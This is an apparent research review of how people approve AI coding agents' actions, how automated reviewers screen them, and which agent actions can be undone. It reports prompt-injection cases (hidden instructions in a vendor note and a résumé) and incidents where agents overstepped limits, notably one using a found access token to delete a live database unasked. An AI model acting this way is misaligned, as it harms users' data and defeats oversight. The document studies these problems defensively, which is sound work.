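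Sometimes even a careful reading of the approval prompt wouldn't reveal the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks harmless, so she can see the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) has a similar case, in which a routine-looking script reads a project's secret settings and tries to send them out.

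In 31 of the 290 incidents reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a contributing factor was a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Developers also have to make these judgments dozens or hundreds of times a day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle the requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most said they look harder at some requests, such as unexpected ones or those to delete files. This is sensible, but it works only if they can tell from the command that it is dangerous.

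Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't seem to check its commands much more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to skip close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents.

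### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured what people did, rather than what they say they do in surveys. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

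The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People would have added little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, testers stopped only six, or about 5%.

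About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer did equally well throughout. The decline fits the laboratory evidence on habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each tester the command. Fatigue within the session can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even when they saw it early.

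The testers had nothing of their own at stake. Even a small bonus made people more careful in Busse and colleagues' experiment, so developers protecting their own work would probably stop more than 13.6%. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the result to justify making the reviewer the default. Gomes and McPeak also argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading repeated prompts, but they too are presenting a company's automated reviewer.

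Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer rejected in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands, but it also missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went too far.

Anthropic has some evidence from people working on their own projects, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker than the experiment in other ways. Users chose which mode to work in and may have used manual approval for riskier projects, and a model graded the harm.

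Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is reasonable advice for an engineer studying one important change, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the same care from someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the day.

### Experiments in which people did better

In three independent experiments, people stopped far more than 13.6% of bad actions. One was the browser game, which recorded about 409,000 decisions. In another, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each.

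In the third study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful or went too far | Share of those that people stopped |
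|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 67% |

Some actions that Yan counted as going too far were hardly harmful. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The group stopped 68% of the other unrequested actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

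The game's players probably did better than Anthropic's testers largely because they knew they were looking for threats. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers, who had no warning and saw just one clearly dangerous command each, missed 86%. Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, as the game's author acknowledges.

The players' suspicion also led them to block safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the computer can rebuild. Just 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands.

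The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did worse than the players even though half of their requests were malicious. The likely reason is that a conventional prompt left out the facts they needed. Other groups saw more:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
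| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, although each group had only 20 people and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. It also took longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take a developer 55 minutes.

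Careless approval takes nearly as much time as careful review for each harmful action stopped, and it misses far more of them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who takes 33 seconds per request and stops 76% of the harmful ones spends about 12 hours for each one she stops. Someone who clicks after two seconds and stops 5% spends about 11 hours, and lets the other 95% through. The estimate for the careful reader is optimistic, because people who saw only one harmful request in 1,000 would probably read less closely than these volunteers did.

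People do especially badly when an attacker has compromised the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *"Are You Sure?": An Empirical Study of Human Perception Vulnerability*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one, a hidden note in a résumé made the agent favor a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. Most of them were judging the agent's work rather than answering approval prompts, but the difficulty is similar because people depend on the agent for much of their information.

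People also can't reliably tell when they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the basic tests. They fixed 28% of these faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. When they missed a fault, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better displays don't necessarily solve this. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's steps made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

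The programmers' vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. In the task right after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. If they had completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but vigilance could fade in the same way when people approve an agent's commands, because most approval prompts show them a long run of harmless ones.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

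Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 article, and 97% according to its August article. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts, although people often cite such figures as proof.

If a developer rejects 30 of the 1,000 commands an agent asks to run, the approval rate is 97%. If five of the 1,000 are harmful, the rate is the same whether the 30 rejected commands include all five or are all merely unhelpful. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because people may have become more careless or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

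Users don't approve everything. They rejected 39% of the plans in which Claude Code describes what it intends to do before starting. Plans are written in ordinary language, come up much less often than commands, and can be judged against what the user wants, which she knows well. The 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise put their effort into planning with the agent beforehand and checking its work afterwards, and rarely watched it while it worked.

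Still, the comparison isn't quite fair, because more plans than commands should be rejected. A first plan often needs improving, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, even when the plan isn't dangerous. Approving a sound plan also doesn't protect anyone from what happens later. The user with the invoices would have approved a plan to send totals to the auditor, since the agent hadn't yet read the vendor's note.

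### How people stop being asked

By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only a program that formats code. But a rule that allows any command beginning with `python` allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

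Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules almost as broad. If these are shares of all users, about half of users have rules this broad. If they are shares only of users who have a rule, about a quarter do. Anthropic doesn't make clear which it means.

Other users switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses approval, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval. This count doesn't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble.

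Yan's experiment gives no evidence that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. One group answered only the 10 prompts that a model had selected, which covered all seven unrequested actions, and approved 46% of the unrequested actions. The group that was asked about all 18 actions approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

A third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw in prompts. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. But the day had only 18 actions, too few to test what happens after hundreds of prompts.

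### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%.

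Anthropic infers that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats this as a change in the form of oversight rather than its disappearance. However, interruptions may have increased partly because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse a command before it runs and can only stop it by interrupting.

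Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

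Interrupting works well when an agent is spending 20 minutes on the wrong solution, because the developer has time to notice. But a hard reset erases her uncommitted work almost instantly, before she can stop it.

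## Which agent actions can be undone, and by whom

After an agent runs a hard reset, the developer can recover her uncommitted work only if she has a copy elsewhere. To judge whether an action can be undone, she therefore has to know what the command does, what copies exist, who can restore them and who has already seen the change.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back and no outside observer. They also propose five classes of agent actions and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

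| Class | What recovery takes | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
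| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a private file to a stranger | Act only with explicit permission |

How easily an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. If an agent deletes data that it can't easily recover, an administrator who can open the backup may be able to restore it.

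Sending something to outsiders counts as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message later. But Waghmare and Sufi disregard notices sent as a side effect. If an agent moves a meeting and the guests get an automatic email, only the calendar change counts. That seems too lenient, since a guest may cancel a flight after reading the email. The authors admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

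### A registry of 536 tools

Agents often use outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets each program offer tools for tasks such as reading a file or issuing a refund. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 of these programs. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Sampled tools for which the review agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
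| No effect | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are irreversible.

The authors produced these draft labels with AI assistance and warn against treating the percentages as measured rates. Sufi's review isn't an independent check, because he is one of the two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Even so, of the 148 tools he rated, he put 67 in a worse class than the draft had and six in a better one. He left another two unrated for lack of evidence. Many of the differences were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could carry out the recovery.

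The result for restorable tools is the most worrying, because an agent may use them first and tell the user afterwards. The review moved 30 of the 31 into a worse class. If the review is more accurate than the draft, agents have very few tools that make changes they can fully reverse by themselves.

The makers of MCP tools can already mark them as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted those marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the resulting class differed from the one in the registry for about a quarter of them. One reason is that the marks can't indicate compensation, so they don't distinguish a refundable purchase from a final one.

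### Why 21.5% of tools can mean 0.8% of actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of these actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

The registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, while Anthropic counted individual actions. If an agent has ten tools, two of them irreversible, and two of its 250 calls use those tools, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its actions are. The registry also labels a tool by the worst it can do, unless a rule covers a narrower use, while Anthropic looked at what the agent did with it.

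*Revisable by Design* confuses the share of reversible tools with the share of reversible actions. It defines a task's "reversibility ratio" as the share of available tools that have no effects or whose effects can be exactly reversed, then uses that ratio to predict how many actions will be costly or impossible to reverse. The ratio in the registry is 67.9%, which would predict at least 321 such actions in every 1,000. That prediction follows only if an agent uses all its tools equally often.

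The share also depends on the agent's work. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher share. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model, which couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected riskier uses to become more common.

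Even if 0.8% is right, those few actions can cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and 1% of each kind are wrong. An irreversible error costs $5,000 and any other error costs $10 to repair. The expected losses are

Irreversible actions: 8 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $400

All other actions: 992 × 0.01 × $10 = $99.20

So the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible account for about 80% of the loss. They would still account for half if an irreversible error did only 124 times as much damage as an ordinary one, and losing a customer database is surely more than 124 times as bad as spoiling a draft.

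A 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is not low from the user's point of view. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, however, so many runs would have none and some would have several.

### Do the classes save any prompts?

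If most actions are harmless, an agent that asks only about the others should interrupt people less. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The runs came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The researchers counted the points at which different rules would have made the agent ask, without rerunning it.

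The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of the 949 runs where somebody had planted hidden instructions.

| When the agent asks | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attackers' actions that trigger a prompt, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| By class, with a check for leaks | 1,904 | 29 |

Sorting actions into classes did not reduce the number of prompts. The last two rules each produced about 1.6 prompts per ordinary run, because nearly every action that changed something in these tasks was compensable at best. Customer service agents mostly make changes that matter to somebody, such as rebooking a flight.

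The gain came from the check for leaks. Once the agent has read any data, this check treats a request to an outside address as irreversible, unless the address is on an approved list. Even a request to fetch a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the last rule caught only 18 attacks, the same number as the rule of asking before any change. A prompt stops an attack only if the person who sees it rejects the action.

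### When undo erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether "restorable" actions can actually be restored. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes changed it afterwards, and a program tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file.

| Later change | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
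|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Also erases the later change | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later change |
| On the same line | Also erases the later change | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Restoring the whole file is the simplest of the three methods, but it was the only one that destroyed anything. The other two sometimes left the agent's edit in place for a person to sort out, which is better than destroying part of the file.

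Git has a similar problem. The documented way to undo an agent's commit is to move the branch back by one commit. If a colleague has added a commit in the meantime, this removes her commit from the branch and leaves the agent's. Her file stays on the disk, so she hasn't lost the work.

In a database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both the table and the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Tests of undo therefore also need to check that later work has survived.

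It may be hard to tell a tool's class from its name. When an agent closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Firefox and Chromium (the basis of Chrome), but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting. The researchers ran small tests on cases they picked, so the results show that a recovery method can fail, but not how often it does.

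### What a coding agent's checkpoints leave out

Claude Code has a built-in form of undo. According to Anthropic, it saves a checkpoint before each prompt, and the user can later rewind the files, the conversation or both. It keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

| What happened | What rewinding the files does |
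|---|---|
| The agent edited a file with its editing tool | Restores the earlier version |
| The agent created a file with that tool | Deletes the file |
| The agent changed or deleted a file with a shell command | Usually nothing |
| A second agent, working for the first, edited a file | Usually nothing |
| The file is a link to one stored elsewhere | Skips it and warns the user |
| The agent deleted a database on a distant server | Nothing |

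Most of the danger is in the third and last rows. An agent would run a hard reset as a shell command. According to Anthropic, rewinding reverses a shell command's effect on a file only if the agent had also changed that file with an editing tool. The developer could therefore recover some of the files the agent had been working on, but not the ones only she had edited.

Checkpoints are still useful for editing code, which is what agents do most. They let a developer try an approach and drop it without losing her starting point. But rewinding restores a file's old contents, so it presumably also erases any changes she has made to that file since the checkpoint, as whole-file restoration did in the tests. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

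### Finding the way back before acting

Some researchers want the agent to work out how to undo an action before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each proposed change against a hand-written list of which actions reverse or compensate for which others. The program assembles a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating action loses points for fees and other effects left behind, and an irreversible effect scores 0.

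The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps. If three steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81, and POLAR allows the action because the threshold is 0.80. A single irreversible step brings the score to 0, and POLAR blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench with six small or mid-sized models in three kinds of customer service. Average task-completion scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. POLAR helped weaker models with airline bookings, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.29 to 0.47. It hurt stronger models, with gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. On those tasks, POLAR often blocked returns of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately want.

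Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. The list for airlines contains no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses blocked almost every change. In separate test runs, this version raised one small model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may simply do better when it is blocked from acting. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a higher score doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR also never tests whether the planned reversal would work.

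A second approach is to record actions as the agent takes them. Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. It divides a repair into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a stack of the actions taken. If a transaction raises the measured severity of the fault, an "undo agent" reverses the actions on the stack, starting with the latest.

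That order avoids the $10 error in the earlier bank example. But a deletion can go on the stack only if the system has saved the data first. And if the measure of severity covers only the running service, it won't register the loss of a backup that nobody is using yet.

An agent that rewinds may repeat its mistake, because it returns to the state in which it made that choice. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment but keeps notes on what went wrong. If an agent installs a new version of a program and the tests fail, it returns to the old version but keeps a note that the new one failed. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on long tasks. Claude Code users can do something similar by restoring their files but keeping the conversation.

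Yu and colleagues roll the agent back to the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. *Revisable by Design* uses a related rule for users who change their instructions mid-task: the agent goes back to just before the first costly or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 simulated runs, the results were about as good as starting over, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

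All of these methods assume that the agent has accurate information about what it has done. *UndoBench* (2026), a test that measures recovery separately from ordinary competence, includes a case in which a payment goes through just before the connection fails. The agent receives only an error, which doesn't show whether the payment went through. Retrying may charge the customer twice, and issuing a refund without checking may refund a payment that never happened.

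### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs an online platform for data courses. On the night of February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He describes what happened next in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Both sites used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud machines and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had put the two sites in one setup to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had recommended keeping them apart. The state file was on his old computer, and without it Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

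He then copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of machines. When the agent unpacked it, the old state file, which listed the real course platform, replaced the new one without his noticing. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots.

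Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. Both explanations are fair, but reading the last command more carefully wouldn't have been enough to prevent the loss, because what it destroyed depended on a file not named in the command.

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a login problem during a routine task in the company's test environment. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

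Jer Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That fits the facts, but an explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the command.

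Crane wrote on Saturday that deleting the volume had also deleted the backups, and that he had restored a three-month-old copy. Customers were arriving to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed, and he spent the day helping rental firms rebuild their records from payments and emails. But Railway had a second set of backups at another site, kept in case of disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after the chief executive stepped in. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

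| | Course platform | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What the person had asked for | Deletion of duplicate machines | A routine task in a test environment |
| What the agent deleted | The live database, servers and network | The volume with the live database |
| Backups the owner could no longer use | Automatic snapshots | Backups tied to the volume |
| What survived | A snapshot that only AWS could see | Railway's off-site backups and a three-month-old copy |
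| Time until the data came back | 24 hours | About two days |
| What changed | Grigorev runs Terraform himself, keeps separate backups and tests a restored copy every day | Railway holds such deletions for 48 hours and delays deleting the backups too |

In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, both deletions were hard to recover rather than irreversible, but neither owner could have known that at the time. They got their data back because a provider had a copy and went to some trouble to restore it. Other customers couldn't count on getting the same help. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume that somebody or something had deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that a deletion made through the programming interface was immediate and permanent.

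Railway already had a 48-hour grace period at the time, but it covered only deletions people made in the dashboard. The agent used the interface for programs, which had no grace period. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that the grace period now applied to both. Two days is plenty for a live database but may be too short for an archive that an agent deletes while nobody is watching.

### Backups the agent can't delete

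In both cases, one command by the agent put the data and the ordinary backups out of the owner's reach. Keeping more snapshots doesn't protect against a command that can delete them all. The data was saved by a copy that the agent's login couldn't touch, as at UniSuper.

An agent can reverse its own action only if it has permission to write the old state back. If the same login can also delete the saved copy, one wrong guess can remove both the original and the copy. The owner can let the agent create copies and restore from them, but allow only a different account to delete them. Permission to restore also needs care, because restores in the tests easily erased a colleague's later work.

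Grigorev's new backups are outside Terraform, so another `terraform destroy` shouldn't remove them. They would be less safe from an agent with full control of his AWS account. He notes that anyone can switch off his new deletion protection with a command, so an agent with his permissions presumably could too. His stronger safeguard is no longer letting agents run the commands.

That depends on the agent having no other means of access. Nobody had given the PocketOS agent permission to delete volumes, but a file it could read contained a token that allowed it. An owner who wants to know what an agent could destroy therefore has to count every password and token it can read, as well as the tools on its official list. This is harder with agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored credential can keep working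 long after the user meant the access to end. In the 435 works it reviews, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving retained information than to recovering from errors in it.

A registry of tools would not have listed the PocketOS deletion either, because the agent sent it with an ordinary command for sending web requests. Waghmare and Sufi treat any call they don't recognize as irreversible, so their rule would presumably have made the agent ask for confirmation. Crane would then have seen a request to delete a volume whose name began "3d2c42fb", with no sign that it held his customers' bookings.

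## Ways of combining approval and undo for agents

A prompt about volume "3d2c42fb" might have helped Crane if it had also described the volume's contents, or if he could have changed his mind within the next two days. Developers combine approval and undo in six main ways, which differ in what a person sees and when. One task illustrates the differences.

Suppose a garden supplier has 12,000 customers. Its sales manager tells an agent to remove the records of inactive customers and email those customers to say that the company has closed their accounts. The agent makes three errors:

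- It counts anyone who hasn't logged in to the website for two years as inactive. That gives 2,000 customers, but 300 of them order by phone.
- Its command to delete the customers also deletes their invoices, because the database removes linked records automatically. The company needs the invoices for its taxes.
- It takes the email addresses from a saved list of all 12,000 customers.

The agent looks things up 30 times, runs five commands to prepare the work and one to delete the records, and sends the emails in 20 batches. So 26 of its 56 actions change something or reach somebody outside the company.

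| Arrangement | Prompts she must answer | Phone customers | Invoices | Mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 26 | She may notice "last_login" in the command | No prompt mentions them | She may recognize the list's name |
| Approve a plan, then let the agent run | 1 | The plan states the rule in plain words | The plan doesn't mention them | The plan looks correct |
| Let an automated reviewer decide | Usually none | The reviewer probably misses them | The reviewer probably misses them | The reviewer may catch the error if it opens the list |
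| Work in a copy, then approve the result | 1 | The summary shows them only if it includes recent orders | The totals show the loss | The totals show 12,000 emails |
| Act at once and notify | 1, for the emails | The company can restore them after a complaint | The company can restore them if the agent saved them too | The prompt may show 12,000 recipients |
| Hold deletions and emails for 48 hours | None, but she gets a notice | She can cancel if she finds out in time | She can cancel if she finds out in time | She can cancel if she checks the queue |

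### Approving each action or the whole plan

The advantage of asking every time is that the agent does nothing without a person's permission. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Claude Code's manual mode, which works this way, for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

The manager has two chances to catch an error in the 26 prompts, and both depend on her noticing a small detail, either the column name "last_login" in the deletion command or the name of the mailing list in the email commands. Twenty of the prompts are nearly identical, so if she allows the first batch of emails, she will probably allow the rest. Anthropic's testers had an easier job, and they stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

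With plan approval, the user answers one question in ordinary language. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore but can't make edits until the user approves a written plan, which the user can also rewrite. The user then chooses whether to approve each later edit or have an automated reviewer oversee the agent.

The garden supplier's plan would include a line such as "find customers who have not logged in for two years". A manager who takes phone orders would probably object to that line before the agent had changed anything. Plan approval is therefore the best of the six methods for catching a false assumption. But she would approve "email these customers", because she wants that done, and the agent departs from the plan only when it picks up the wrong list. The plan also omits the deletion of the invoices, because that is an unforeseen effect of the agent's command.

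### How an automated reviewer decides

By November 12, 2026, Claude Code started interactive sessions with its automated reviewer on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, such as "never run this command". It then allows read-only actions, and it allows most edits inside the project folder because the user can inspect them later through version control. The remaining actions, mainly commands and uses of outside services, go to the reviewing model.

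Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's own explanations because they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already agreed. The reviewer works out what a command would really do, checks it against a list of dangerous kinds of action and a list of exceptions, and decides whether the user authorized it. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only her own copies.

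The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same information more carefully before making the final decision.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the reviewer treats these as reasons to block. But the software may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

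Gomes and McPeak similarly tell the reviewer in Cursor to be lenient when little is at stake and stricter when an error would matter more. It can also open files, because a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. In repeated tests, it sometimes allowed the same action six times out of ten and blocked it the other four. The developers usually took this inconsistency as a sign that their rules were unclear.

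In the garden supplier's case, either reviewer would probably approve the deletion, since the manager asked for it. A reviewer that opens files might count 12,000 addresses and block the first batch of emails. But neither reviewer has any evidence that some customers order by phone.

### What the reviewers miss and how often they interrupt

In March 2026, Anthropic reported tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

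| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful stage reduced needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but let more bad actions through. Because there were only 52 bad actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Even if the automated reviewer wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms. If ten actions in 10,000 overreach, the reviewer stops about eight of them but also blocks 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six is justified. This is a good reason to send blocked actions back to the agent first, because a person who had to review every block would soon learn that most were false alarms.

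In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The manager's instruction could be misread in the same way, because she clearly consented to deleting customers but not to deleting their invoices.

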